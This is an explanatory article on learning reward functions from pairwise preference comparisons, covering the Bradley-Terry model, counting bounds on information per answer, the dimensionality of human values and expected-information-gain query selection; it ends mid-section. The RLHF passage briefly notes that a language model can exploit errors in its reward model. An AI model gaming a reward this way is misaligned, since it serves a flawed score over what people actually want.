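# Choosing preference comparisons by expected information gain: how it works, how far it scales, and what it leaves unlearned

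## Learning a reward function from comparisons

A reward function assigns a number to each possible outcome, with higher numbers for outcomes that a person wants more. Reinforcement learning, in which a system improves by trial and error, can use this function to train a robot, a game-playing program or a language model to produce outcomes that score well. Obtaining the function is the hard part, because people often recognise what they want when they see it but cannot write it down. A common workaround is to show them two outcomes at a time and ask which one they prefer.

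Each such question is called a query, and a query together with its answer is a comparison. A computer can estimate the person's reward function from many comparisons, and this estimate is called the reward model. A single answer provides very little information, so the choice of pairs matters. Information-gain query selection chooses the pair whose answer is expected to reveal the most about the reward function.

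### Why people compare instead of scoring

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike et al., 2017) gives the example of a robot that should clean a table or scramble an egg. The reward would have to be a function of the robot's sensor readings, and it is not clear how to construct that function. A programmer can write a simpler approximation, but the robot may then maximise it without doing what the programmer wanted.

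The same researchers taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. According to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), the team spent two hours writing a reward formula by hand, which multiplied the robot's backward roll by a weighted sum of its height and two other quantities. The robot learned to flip from this formula, but the flip was "a lot less elegant" than the one it learned from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. This is only an illustration of the problem, because it covers one behaviour and the researchers themselves made the comparisons and judged the elegance.

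People could also demonstrate what they want, but not if the task is beyond them. In *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy*, a thesis on robots that learn from people, Bıyık (2022) adds that a robot arm with many joints is hard to steer by remote control. Even a competent demonstration can fail to show what the person wants. Bıyık cites work suggesting that people want an autonomous car to drive more timidly than they drive themselves. If so, a car that copied its owner's driving would not drive as the owner wants.

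Christiano and colleagues found that people gave consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent scores, such as a mark out of ten for each outcome. One reason may be that, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out, a score depends on a baseline in the rater's head, whereas in a comparison the other outcome is the baseline. To check what the learning algorithm loses by using comparisons, Christiano and colleagues replaced the person with a program that knew the true reward and gave either exact scores or comparisons. On simulated robot tasks the comparisons worked much better, probably because the size of the rewards varied so much that exact scores were hard to predict. On Atari video games neither kind of feedback was consistently better.

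A comparison gives less information than a demonstration. It only shows which of two whole trajectories (sequences of states and actions) the person prefers, while a demonstration shows what the person would do at every moment of a task. Bıyık treats this as the main weakness of the method and the reason to choose queries carefully.

### From answers to behaviour

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) uses comparisons to train a system's behaviour. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the standard version for language models to an audience of statisticians. Developers first train a language model to imitate good responses written by people. They then show annotators pairs of responses to the same prompt and fit a reward model to the annotators' choices. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model so that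 its responses score higher on the reward model, with a penalty for drifting far from where it started, because the language model can otherwise exploit errors in the reward model. Developers train robots in much the same way, with annotators comparing video clips instead of text. RLHF is now one of several methods used on language models after their initial training. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, places it alongside imitation of example responses and reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, and describes its role as mainly teaching style and preferences that are hard to quantify.

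The number of answers needed varies widely between tasks. The backflip took about 900. Two years later, OpenAI's *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences* (2019) reported 60,000 human labels for teaching a language model to summarise. The projects differ too much for the ratio to mean much, but the figures help explain why people would want to ask fewer questions.

### The Bradley-Terry model

To learn from choices, a system needs an assumption about how rewards produce them. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, which statisticians first used for ranking items from paired comparisons. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of outcomes A and B. Then

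P(person chooses A over B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

The expression on the right is the logistic function of the reward difference. If r(A) = 2 and r(B) = 1, the difference is 1 and the person chooses A with probability 0.73. A difference of 0 gives 0.5, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. In the same way, the gap between two chess players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

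The formula depends only on the difference between rewards, so adding 5 to every reward changes no probability, and comparisons cannot fix the zero point of the scale. Doubling every reward pushes the probabilities towards 0 or 1, so the spread of the rewards also reflects how consistently the person answers. Some versions of the formula, including Bıyık's, make this explicit by multiplying the difference by a "rationality coefficient", which is large for a person who nearly always picks the better outcome.

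The assumption is convenient, but it somewhat overstates how reliable people are. It implies that they almost never make mistakes when one outcome is much better than the other, whereas real annotators sometimes misread a clip or press the wrong button. Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the person answers at random 10 percent of the time. This lowers the probability of choosing the better outcome from 0.95 to 0.91 for a reward difference of 3, and caps it at 0.95 however large the difference is.

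Fitting a reward model then means searching for the reward function that makes the observed answers most probable. For a neural network, this is done by ordinary gradient descent.

### Linear rewards and the posterior

The simplest reward model is a weighted sum of features, where a feature is some property of an outcome that the model takes as input or computes:

r(x) = w₁φ₁(x) + w₂φ₂(x) + … + w_dφ_d(x).

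Here φ₁(x) to φ_d(x) are the d features of outcome x, and the weights w₁ to w_d express how much the person cares about each. For a car journey, the features might be average speed and distance to the nearest other car. The features are given, and the system has to learn the weights. Properties that people care about but that are missing from the features are a separate problem.

Reward models for language are closer to this than they look. Developers commonly take a pretrained language model and replace its output layer with one that computes a single number. In the simplest case, that number is a weighted sum of the features in the network's last internal layer. Liu and colleagues list 768 such features for the smallest GPT-2 and 12,288 for the largest GPT-3, both now old models. In practice, training also changes the rest of the network, so there is more to learn than one weight per feature.

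A fitted reward model is a single best guess, but choosing queries also requires a measure of how uncertain that guess is. Bayesian updating provides one. The system starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each possible set of weights. After each answer, it multiplies each set's probability by the probability that a person with those weights would have given that answer, then rescales the products to sum to one. The result is the posterior, the probability distribution over reward functions given the answers so far, which serves as the prior for the next answer.

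Suppose a car's passenger is one of two types, equally likely at the start. The hurried type gives speed a weight of 2 and distance a weight of 1; the cautious type has these weights the other way round. The car offers ride A, with speed 1 and distance 0, or ride B, with speed 0 and distance 1. For the hurried type the rewards are 2 and 1, so that type picks A with probability 0.73. The cautious type picks A with probability 0.27. If the passenger picks A, the posterior probability of "hurried" rises from 0.5 to

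(0.5 × 0.73) / (0.5 × 0.73 + 0.5 × 0.27) = 0.73.

A second choice of A from a similar pair raises the probability to 0.88, while a choice of B would have brought it back to 0.5. Real applications replace the two types with a continuous space of weights, with one dimension for each feature. The rule is the same but the arithmetic is much harder, and Bıyık concedes that the Bayesian approach is difficult in practice for reward functions with many parameters.

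### Entropy, mutual information and two kinds of uncertainty

Information theory uses bits to measure how much we learn from an answer. The entropy of an uncertain event, also measured in bits, is the sum of −p log₂ p over its possible results, where p is the probability of each result. A fair coin flip has an entropy of 1 bit, the maximum for an event with two possible results. A coin that lands heads 90 percent of the time has an entropy of 0.47 bits because its result is easier to guess, and a coin with two heads has an entropy of 0.

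Mutual information measures how much one uncertain thing reveals about another. Imagine a bag with two coins, one that lands heads 90 percent of the time and one that lands heads 10 percent of the time. Someone draws a coin without looking and tosses it. Before the toss, heads and tails are equally likely, so the result has an entropy of 1 bit. If the person knew which coin it was, the entropy would be 0.47 bits. The difference, 0.53 bits, is the mutual information between the result and the identity of the coin:

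I(result; coin) = H(result) − H(result, given the coin).

It works in the other direction as well. Seeing the result reduces the uncertainty about the coin by 0.53 bits on average.

With a person in place of the coin, the 0.47 bits correspond to answer noise, which is the randomness that would remain in the answer even if the system knew the reward function exactly. The 0.53 bits correspond to model uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the reward function itself. More answers reduce model uncertainty but not answer noise, because a person who is torn between two outcomes will still be torn after the system has learned everything about that person.

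Noise in the passenger's answers and uncertainty about the passenger's type are easy to confuse, because both can make an answer hard to predict. If the car offers its passenger two identical rides, the answer is a fair coin toss. It has one bit of entropy, but all of it is noise, so the system learns nothing about the passenger. The choice between rides A and B is also evenly balanced at the start, but the answer has 0.16 bits of mutual information with the passenger's type. If A and B were three times as far apart on both features, it would have 0.72 bits, because the hurried and the cautious passenger would then disagree almost every time.

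The backflip system handled answer noise and model uncertainty separately. It accounted for answer noise by assuming that some answers were random. To estimate model uncertainty, Christiano and colleagues trained an ensemble of reward models, usually three, each on its own random resample of the comparisons. If all three models give each clip in a pair a 50 percent chance of being preferred, the clips are probably equally good. If one model confidently favors the first clip and another confidently favors the second, the comparisons so far are not enough to determine which is better.

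### Passive collection and active selection

In the simplest approach, passive selection, developers draw pairs at random from a pool of candidate outcomes, collect the answers and then fit the reward model. In active selection, the system uses what it has already learned to choose the next pair. Liu and colleagues treat this choice as a problem of experimental design, the branch of statistics that deals with which measurements to take when they are expensive.

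Actively selecting comparisons differs from continuing to collect them while the system trains. Continued collection clearly helped in the 2017 experiments by Christiano and colleagues. When they collected all the comparisons at the start, the reward model captured only part of the true reward, and in Pong the program sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. Active selection had more mixed results. The system drew ten times as many candidate pairs as it needed and showed people those on which the ensemble disagreed most, but on some tasks this did worse than random selection. The researchers called their rule a crude approximation and thought a better one would estimate the value of each answer before asking for it.

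Expected information gain is one such estimate. How much it can help depends partly on the size of the problem. A person can answer hundreds or thousands of queries, and each answer gives at most one bit of information, while the reward function may vary along thousands of dimensions. Can so few answers be enough if the pairs are chosen well? And does the method still work when the outcomes are texts written by a language model and the reward model is a large neural network rather than a short list of weights on hand-picked features?

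## How much information comparisons supply and how much a reward function needs

The comparisons that people can realistically answer supply a limited number of bits, and a reward function takes some number of bits to specify. If the answers supply fewer bits than the reward function needs, no way of choosing queries can make up the difference. Both numbers can be roughly estimated, although the number a reward function needs depends heavily on how many dimensions human values have, and the evidence on that is weak.

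### The ceiling on one answer

One answer to a two-way comparison gives at most 1 bit of information about the reward function, because the answer's entropy is at most 1 bit and noise can only reduce what it reveals. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, say this limit is why reward learning often takes thousands of queries. Together, n answers give at most n bits, even if the system chooses each query after seeing the previous answers.

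Real people give less, because they do not always pick the outcome with the higher reward. Suppose that a person does so with probability at most p, whatever the pair, where p is between 0.5 and 1. Someone who knew the reward function would then still face an entropy of at least

h(p) = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p),

which is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability p. Each answer therefore carries at most 1 − h(p) bits.

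With p = 0.75, h(p) is 0.81 and the ceiling falls to 0.19 bits. In the Bradley-Terry model, 75 percent corresponds to a reward difference of 1.1. The ceiling is 0.53 bits for a person who is right 90 percent of the time and only 0.03 bits at 60 percent, so one answer from the more reliable person can supply as much information as 18 from the other.

These figures apply to a person who is never more reliable than p. If 75 percent is only an average, the answers can carry more information. Someone who answers half the pairs perfectly and guesses at random on the other half is also right 75 percent of the time, but gives an average of 0.5 bits per answer. An average reliability of 75 percent can mean anything from 0.19 to 0.5 bits per answer, depending on how much reliability varies between pairs.

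### How reliable people are

The direct way to measure how noisy a person's answers are is to ask the same question again later. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of what people want from chat assistants that remember them, did this with ten participants. After three days, they preferred the same response as before in 68.0 percent of 75 comparisons. If a person picks the better response with probability p each time, and the two occasions are independent, the probability of repeating an answer is p² + (1 − p)². A rate of 68 percent then gives p = 0.80, so each answer supplies at most 0.28 bits. If reliability varies between pairs, this limit can be as high as 0.36 bits.

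The sample is small enough that chance alone could have moved the 68 percent by ten points in either direction. The participants may also have remembered some of their answers, or changed their minds. The difference between strong and weak preferences seems more robust. People who had called one response "much better" chose it again 73.9 percent of the time, against 58.6 percent for "slightly better". The same formula gives 0.38 bits per answer for the strong preferences and 0.13 for the weak ones. The researchers then tested models only on the "much better" comparisons.

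A preference may be weak, with the evaluator answering almost at random, because the two responses are about equally good or because telling them apart takes more reading than the evaluator is willing to do. *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) treats the evaluator as having limited attention and deciding how much of it to give each pair. More time would help only with the pairs that need more reading.

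Most preference datasets report agreement between people instead. In *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts judged each of 5,651 pairs of research reports written by language models. Two experts agreed 71.4 percent of the time, and all three agreed on 57.8 percent of the pairs. They agreed more about law and science than about the arts and daily life. The paper treats 71.4 percent as a practical upper bound on the accuracy of any model trained on these answers, but this is probably too low. If the experts make independent errors, 71.4 percent agreement implies that each is right 83 percent of the time, so a model that always identified the better report would match an individual expert that often. Other datasets show similar agreement. For example, *TaP* (2025) found nearly 80 percent on a sample of 300 prompts.

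Wang, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *HelpSteer3-Preference*, report a higher figure, a weighted kappa of 0.89, for 40,476 comparisons of language-model responses. (Kappa measures agreement beyond chance; 1 is perfect.) They collected three to five annotations of each pair, kept the three that agreed most, and discarded the pair if even those three were far apart. This is a sensible way to build a clean training set, but the 0.89 mostly describes agreement among the annotations they kept.

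The measured rate of agreement also depends on how ties are counted. When people compared research ideas for *Distill, Debate, Discover* (2026), two of them gave the same verdict in 44 percent of cases and contradicted each other in 10 percent. In the remaining 46 percent, one saw a tie and the other did not. Their agreement rate is 44 percent if those cases count as disagreement and 90 percent if they count as agreement.

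### Disagreement between people is not noise within a person

Converting an agreement rate between annotators into p and treating it as answer noise can be badly wrong, because annotators also disagree when their preferences differ. If half the annotators always prefer the shorter response and half always prefer the longer one, two annotators drawn at random agree on 50 percent of pairs. That is the same rate as if everyone answered at random, yet each answer gives a full bit of information about the person who gave it.

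*Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity* (Eldagla, Rane and colleagues, 2026) tests its method on an artificial population with this property. Each of 60 simulated users had a fixed reward function and answered without noise. Two users gave opposite answers on 37 percent of the response pairs. A single reward function fitted to everyone predicted 52 percent of answers correctly, barely better than chance, whereas each user's own reward function predicted all of that user's answers.

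Real annotators show some of the same pattern. In *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), people rated how similar two responses were on a five-point scale, then rated some of the pairs again much later in reversed order. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original, while different annotators disagreed more, especially about meaning. People may well be less consistent about their preferences than about similarity. *Artificial Hivemind* (2025) collected many annotations of each pair of answers to open-ended questions to study how opinions varied.

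Differences between people act like noise when the system is learning one reward function for a whole population, because the answer to a query depends on who sees it. If the system is instead learning one person's reward function, those differences are information, but only that person's answers count directly, so there are far fewer to learn from.

### The size of the budget

The table converts several collections of comparisons into bits, counting one answer per pair, first at the maximum of 1 bit and then at 0.19 bits. The last two rows are for individuals. Eldagla and colleagues used data from 200 unusually active participants in Community Alignment, a dataset covering about 15,000 people in five countries. *LoRe* (Bose, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) used data from 40 paid workers who had compared summaries of Reddit posts.

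| Comparisons | Answers | Bits at the ceiling | Bits at 0.19 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backflip (2017) | 900 | 900 | 170 |
| *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics* | 5,651 | 5,651 | 1,100 |
| Wang and colleagues | 40,476 | 40,476 | 7,700 |
| One median user in Eldagla and colleagues | 225 | 225 | 43 |
| One average worker in Bose and colleagues | 4,000 | 4,000 | 760 |

Asking three people about each pair at most triples the information collected, and answers with more than two options can also carry more, but neither changes the order of magnitude. Wang and colleagues employed more than 6,400 annotators in 77 countries and regions, and the average annotator judged about 20 to 30 pairs, so even a large dataset may contain very little information about any one person.

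### Counting the bits a reward function needs

For a linear reward model, multiplying all the weights by a positive number does not change which outcomes the person prefers, so the ranking depends only on the direction of the weight vector. A direction in d dimensions corresponds to a point on a sphere and has d − 1 free coordinates, just as a place on Earth has two, latitude and longitude.

Suppose that the system has to find this direction to within an angle of ε radians. An estimate is then good enough for all the true directions inside a small cap of radius ε around it. Halving the radius shrinks the cap by a factor of about 2^(d−1), and covering the whole sphere takes about (1/ε)^(d−1) caps. After n two-way answers the system has seen one of at most 2ⁿ possible sequences, so it can arrive at no more than 2ⁿ different estimates. To have one within reach of every possible direction, it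 needs

2ⁿ ≥ (1/ε)^(d−1), or n ≥ (d − 1) log₂(1/ε).

This argument holds however the system selects its queries. Luck is also unlikely to make up for missing answers, because if the system is ten answers short, its estimates cover at most about one direction in a thousand.

An angle of 0.1 radians is about 6 degrees. If the pairs differ in random directions, an estimate that is off by 0.1 radians ranks about 3 percent of them the wrong way round. This precision costs log₂ 10 = 3.3 bits per dimension:

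| Dimensions | Bits needed | Answers at 0.19 bits each |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 30 | 160 |
| 1,000 | 3,300 | 17,500 |
| 1,000,000 | 3.3 million | 17.5 million |

The information a reward function needs grows more slowly with precision than with the number of dimensions. Halving ε adds one bit per dimension, and accepting 10 percent of pairs in the wrong order instead of 3 percent only halves the total number of bits. Doubling the number of dimensions doubles the total at any precision.

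The right-hand column gives a lower bound on the number of answers needed from a person whose reliability never exceeds 75 percent. The actual number would match this bound only if every answer supplied the full 0.19 bits and none repeated information from earlier answers. When answers are noisy, the number also grows faster than logarithmically with precision, because the last details depend on comparisons between options the person values almost equally, where the answers are less reliable.

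Two theoretical papers derive similar bounds. *The Alignment Bottleneck* (2025) models human feedback as a channel with limited capacity and proves that the system's error cannot fall below a level set by that capacity, however many labels it receives. The paper leaves measuring the capacity of real feedback to future work. *Semantic Rate-Distortion for Bounded Multi-Agent Communication* (2026) derives a minimum number of comparisons. This minimum grows in proportion to the gap, in bits, between the distinctions an AI system can draw and those a person can draw, but only logarithmically with accuracy. The paper assumes that each comparison supplies 1 to 2 bits and uses 2 in the formula. A two-way answer supplies at most 1 bit, so the main term should be at least twice as large.

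At 0.19 bits per answer, Wang and colleagues' 40,476 comparisons could specify a reward function with about 2,300 dimensions at best. The 900 answers about backflips would be enough for about 50 dimensions, and the median user in the Community Alignment sample gave enough answers for about 14. Bose and colleagues represent each response by 4,096 features, and finding a direction in that space takes 13,600 bits, or about 72,000 answers. An afternoon of comparisons might be enough to specify human values if they have ten dimensions, but comparisons alone will never specify them if they have a million.

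### How many dimensions human values have

The case for a large number is that people care about different things in different situations. Wang and colleagues asked annotators to check whether code had enough comments and followed an established style, and whether a response was in the right language. For stories, they mentioned creativity, pace and plot. None of these attributes helps much in judging a medical answer or a letter of condolence. Each new kind of task seems to need its own list of attributes, and there are a great many kinds of task.

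Sparse autoencoders also find many candidate features inside reward models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that re-expresses a model's internal activity as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) found too many features to interpret by hand, so it used GPT-4o to describe them. One feature was active on calculations and programming, another on privacy and respectful communication. The paper then sorted features by whether their activity was associated with responses that people prefer or reject. This shows that a reward model has many features it could use, but not that people weigh them independently, since a thousand correlated features might express a handful of concerns.

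*SparseRM* (2025), which predicts preferences from only the most prominent features, suggests that a reward function needs just a handful of them. For TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, four of the ten leading features concerned whether a statement was correct. But the answers in each TruthfulQA pair differ mainly in whether they are true, so we would expect few other features to matter.

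The most cited evidence that reward functions need few dimensions comes from studies of how preferences vary between people. The preferences can be arranged in a matrix with one row for each person and one column for each pair of responses. If everyone's reward function is a mixture of the same B basic reward functions, the corresponding matrix of reward differences has rank B, and a system that knows the basic functions needs to learn only B numbers about a new person. *Low-Rank Contextual Reinforcement Learning from Heterogeneous Human Feedback* (2024) states the assumption that a small number of latent factors often governs how preferences vary. The evidence it cites includes *LoRe* and a paper on efficient ways to fine-tune language models, but the fine-tuning paper is about network weights, not people.

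Bose and colleagues fitted such a model on top of the 4,096 features, choosing the value of B in the range 2 to 50 that best predicted held-out answers. On PRISM, a dataset of conversations with 1,500 people from 75 countries, they reported 71 percent accuracy, against 62.5 percent for a single reward model shared by everyone. This is not good evidence that a few numbers per person are both necessary and sufficient, because Eldagla and colleagues found a bug in the released code. It formatted the rejected response as a Python list, with brackets and quotation marks, and the chosen response as ordinary text, so the model could distinguish them by format alone. Fixing the bug lowered accuracy on held-out pairs from about 98 percent to about 59 percent, no better than the ready-made reward model that supplied the features. Eldagla and colleagues write that the *LoRe* researchers confirmed the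 problem in private correspondence.

Shenfeld, Faltings and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, found that using more than six basic reward functions brought little further improvement on PRISM. The singular values of the preference matrix, which measure how much each successive factor contributes, levelled off at about the same point. However, few people in PRISM had judged the same responses, so the researchers filled in the matrix by having language models play the participants. The six factors may therefore reflect how language models imitate people as much as they reflect people themselves. The test also allowed only 40 answers per user, which may be too few to estimate a seventh weight even if one exists.

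#### One shared direction

Eldagla and colleagues also tested whether modeling individual differences helps at all. Their model computes each person's weights by adding a personal deviation to a population average. On Community Alignment, the full model was about 3 percentage points more accurate than the ready-made reward model. Setting every personal deviation to zero changed accuracy by less than a tenth of a point, well within the margin of error. The personal deviations gave no reliable benefit on PRISM either.

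Adapting the model to new users failed too. With five answers per person, the adapted model did slightly worse than the population average, and with 50 it did no better. The counting bound makes this less surprising, because specifying a direction among eight basic reward functions takes about 23 bits, and 50 answers at 0.19 bits each carry fewer than 10. The bound explains less well why the personal terms also failed to help for the 141 users with at least 200 comparisons each.

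The method finds personal preferences when they are strong enough. When the researchers planted an artificial preference in the PRISM data by splitting users into two groups with opposite tastes, accuracy rose from 54 to 83 percent. They note that the real data could still contain weaker preferences, or preferences that the features express differently.

The measurements range from six dimensions of individual variation to none that anyone could detect. Neither number is the d in the counting bound, because these studies measure how people differ from one another, and a reward function can have many attributes even if everyone shares it. If all people cared about the same 500 attributes with the same weights, the preference matrix would have rank one, but finding the shared direction would still take about 1,700 bits. The population direction that Eldagla and colleagues fitted is a vector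 with 4,096 components. Low rank would mean that a large group can supply most of those bits together, leaving each new person to supply only a few.

Eldagla and colleagues also tried to describe the shared direction in words, which gives another way to count. They had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write pairs of responses that differed in one named concept, such as confidence or formatting, and took the average difference in features as that concept's direction. The effective rank of eleven such directions was 3.48. It would have been 11 if they were perpendicular and equally long. The directions for "safety" and "values" were nearly identical. People can tell safety from values, so the overlap may come from the features or from how Claude wrote the examples. When the researchers had another language model write the examples for six of the concepts, the new direction for repetition was slightly more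 than 90 degrees from the old one.

### Attributes that a dataset never varies

All these counts can miss attributes. In a linear reward model, attribute k affects an answer only through its weight times the difference in its value between the two outcomes, w_k(φ_k(A) − φ_k(B)). If the two outcomes in every pair have the same value of the attribute, this term is always zero and the answers give no information about the weight. An analysis of the dataset will find one factor fewer than people have, and will not show that anything is missing.

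For one of their datasets, Shenfeld and colleagues chose seven attributes, such as the length of a response, and gave each of 84 simulated users two randomly chosen preferences about them. They then recovered factors with descriptions like "Informal vs. Formal" and "Conciseness vs. Elaborateness". It is encouraging that the method found attributes the researchers had put in, but it could not have found any beyond those seven.

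Datasets of real preferences have the same problem in a less obvious form. Wang and colleagues removed prompts and responses that contained profanity, harmful or illegal content, or personal information. There are good reasons to spare annotators this material, but as a result the 40,476 comparisons contain very little evidence of how strongly people object to it. They also removed the pairs on which annotators disagreed most, where a factor that divides people would be easiest to see.

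Rare attributes are nearly as hard to detect as absent ones. If only one pair in a thousand involves a breach of confidence, 225 answers from one person will usually include no such pair. The person may still care more about keeping confidences than about formatting, which differs in almost every pair. A factor's share of the variation in a dataset depends on both how often the attribute varies there and how much people care about it.

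### Pretraining as a prior

The counting bound treats every direction as equally likely at the start, but a system that starts with information about people needs fewer bits. The entropy of the prior at the required precision determines how many bits it needs. If a reward model has a million weights but the prior leaves only 1,024 equally likely reward functions, 10 bits are enough to identify the right one.

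Continuous weights work in a similar way. Suppose the prior uncertainty about each weight is independent and bell-shaped, with a standard deviation of 1 for the first weight, 1/2 for the second, 1/3 for the third and so on, and each weight must be known to within about 0.01. Learning weight k then takes log₂(100/k) bits, up to the hundredth weight. Later weights take none, because the prior already fixes them closely enough. The total is 140 bits, even if the reward model has a billion weights. The effective dimension, which is the number of independent directions that matter and are still uncertain, is 100.

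A network's parameter count also overstates how much information a reward function needs, because many different parameter settings compute the same function. Even in a linear model, as Liu and colleagues point out, comparisons can identify only the directions in parameter space that change reward differences. Zhou and Biyik track uncertainty only within a subspace that has far fewer dimensions than the network has parameters, building on evidence that good solutions for a large network can lie in such a subspace. They tested this on simulated control tasks, so we don't yet know how small the subspace can be for language.

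There is strong indirect evidence that pretraining reduces how much information a reward function for language needs from comparisons. Wang and colleagues trained reward models on their comparisons, starting from a version of Llama with 70 billion parameters. The best one chose the right response 82.4 percent of the time on RM-Bench, a test that covers chat, safety, mathematics and code. Each of their labels takes one of seven values, ranging from one response being much better to the other being much better, so all the labels together contain less than 114,000 bits, a tiny fraction of what it would take to specify 70 billion parameters from nothing. Nearly everything the reward model needed must have been in the network before it was trained on the comparisons. Some of this is knowledge of what is true rather than of what people want, since recognising a correct answer helps a great deal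 with mathematics and code.

Other users' answers can also serve as a prior. Shenfeld and colleagues learned a set of basic reward functions from simulated users, then fitted the weights for 28 real volunteers from 15 comparisons each, which carry at most 15 bits per person. The volunteers preferred the personalised responses to GPT-4o's standard ones 67 percent of the time, with a margin of error of about ten points. Specifying a direction in six dimensions to within 0.1 radians takes 17 bits, so 15 answers is roughly the right range for a problem of about that size. The study was small, however, and beating a standard response takes much less information than knowing a person's reward function accurately.

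Relying on a prior in this way assumes that it is right. For pretraining, this means assuming that what people have written is a good guide to what this person wants, even in situations few people have written about, and that the network's features can express the relevant attributes. The assumption is probably safest where people largely agree. A system would most need comparisons from the person when people disagree or when responses are similar in quality, and *Artificial Hivemind* found that the scores of several kinds of model, including reward models, correlated notably less with human ratings in those cases.

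A prior also reduces the number of answers needed more for some people than for others. Under a questioning scheme that is efficient on average, identifying a reward function takes about log₂(1/q) noiseless answers, where q is its prior probability. That is about 10 answers for a person whose reward function has a prior probability of one in a thousand, and about 30 for someone with unusual values whose reward function has a prior probability of one in a billion. If the prior assigns a person's reward function zero probability, no number of answers can identify it.

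## The expected-information-gain criterion

If the answers a system can collect carry only a few hundred bits in total, it should not waste them on questions whose answers it can already guess or that the person can only answer at random. Expected information gain is low for both kinds of question. It is the mutual information between the answer to a question and the reward function, and the system asks the question for which it is highest.

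### From experimental design to reward learning

The score is decades older than reward learning. Lindley (1956) proposed it in *On a Measure of the Information Provided by an Experiment* as a way to compare and design experiments. It measures an experiment's value as the average reduction in entropy from the prior to the posterior. Lindley had in mind experiments meant to gain knowledge about the world rather than to reach a decision.

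MacKay (1992), in *Information-Based Objective Functions for Active Data Selection*, used the same idea to choose training data for a learning system. MacKay noted that the choice of data does not depend on how the trained model will be used. This helps when that use is unknown, but when it is known, the system may collect data on details that affect no decision. MacKay also warned that the calculation assumes the truth is among the system's hypotheses, and thought this might be its main weakness.

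In *Bayesian Active Learning for Classification and Preference Learning*, Houlsby, Huszár and colleagues (2011) made the score practical for models with very many parameters. They showed that their method, BALD ("Bayesian Active Learning by Disagreement"), also applies to preference comparisons, because choosing between two outcomes is an ordinary yes-or-no classification problem if the model predicts the difference in their rewards.

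In the robotics paper *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* (2017), Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues used a different score, volume removal, to choose comparisons for a simulated car. In *Asking Easy Questions* (2019), Bıyık, Palan and colleagues found a flaw in volume removal and replaced it with information gain.

### Two ways to write the same quantity

Let w be the weights of the reward function and q the person's answer to a query. By definition, the expected information gain is the expected fall in the entropy of the posterior:

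gain = H(w) − E_q[H(w | q)].

Entropy is an average of −log₂ P, so we can also write this as

gain = E[log₂ P(w | q) − log₂ P(w)].

The average runs over the reward functions in the current posterior and the answers that a person with each of them would give. By Bayes' rule, P(w | q) / P(w) equals P(q | w) / P(q), which gives the form that Houlsby and colleagues used:

gain = E[log₂ P(q | w) − log₂ P(q)] = H(q) − E_w[H(q | w)].

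H(q) is the entropy of the system's predicted answer, averaged over every reward function it considers possible. E_w[H(q | w)] is the expected noise in the answer. For a two-way comparison, let p be the probability that a person with weights w chooses A, and let p̄ be the average of p over the posterior. The expected information gain is then h(p̄) − E[h(p)], where h(x) is the entropy of a coin that lands heads with probability x.

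The two forms are equal, but the second is far easier to compute. The first requires the entropy of a distribution over all the weights for each possible answer to each candidate pair, so 500,000 pairs would mean computing a million hypothetical posteriors. The second requires only the current posterior, which in practice the system represents by a sample of reward functions, and the entropies of distributions over the two possible answers. Houlsby and colleagues add that the first form is not well defined for models with infinitely many parameters.

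A designer can also choose which parameters the information gain covers. When the person's consistency is unknown, a system that treats it as one more weight to learn may ask some questions mainly to find out how noisy the answers are. Houlsby and colleagues give a version of the formula that averages over such side parameters and counts only information about the parameters of interest. In an appendix, Bıyık and colleagues apply the same principle to comparisons. They find that it takes much more computation than learning everything together, though they expect learning everything together to perform somewhat worse.

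### Disagreement and unpredictability

Suppose the posterior consists of two equally probable groups of reward functions, and all the functions in a group give the same probability of choosing A. The table shows four possible queries.

| Probability of choosing A in each group | Entropy of the answer (bits) | Expected noise (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
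| 0.95 and 0.95 | 0.29 | 0.29 | 0 |
| 0.95 and 0.05 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| 0.7 and 0.3 | 1 | 0.88 | 0.12 |

If everyone is undecided between the outcomes, or everyone strongly favours A, the answer cannot distinguish the groups and the gain is zero. The gain is large only when the groups make confident, conflicting predictions.

A simpler rule, uncertainty sampling, chooses the query whose answer is hardest to predict. It scores queries only by the entropy of the answer, so three of these four get the same score, although their gains range from 0 to 0.71 bits. It can also choose the worse of two queries. Suppose the groups that give 0.95 and 0.05 have probabilities of three quarters and one quarter. The answer then has an entropy of 0.85 bits, and the gain is 0.56 bits. Uncertainty sampling would instead choose to ask about two identical outcomes, because that answer has an entropy of 1 bit.

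Ignoring the noise is harmless when it is the same for every query, because subtracting a constant does not change the ranking. Houlsby and colleagues explain that statisticians proposed this kind of rule for measurements with constant noise. But in a comparison, the noise ranges from nearly 0 bits for a lopsided pair to 1 bit for a tie. Houlsby and colleagues cite demonstrations on toy classification problems in which the rule kept selecting points near the class boundary or where the labels were noisy.

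### Volume removal and its flaw

Volume removal treats learning as cutting away part of the space of possible weights. After an answer, the system updates the probability of each set of weights as usual, but leaves out the final rescaling. The total probability then shrinks from 1 to P(q), so the answer has "removed" 1 − P(q). For a two-way comparison, the expected amount removed is

p̄(1 − p̄) + (1 − p̄)p̄ = 2p̄(1 − p̄).

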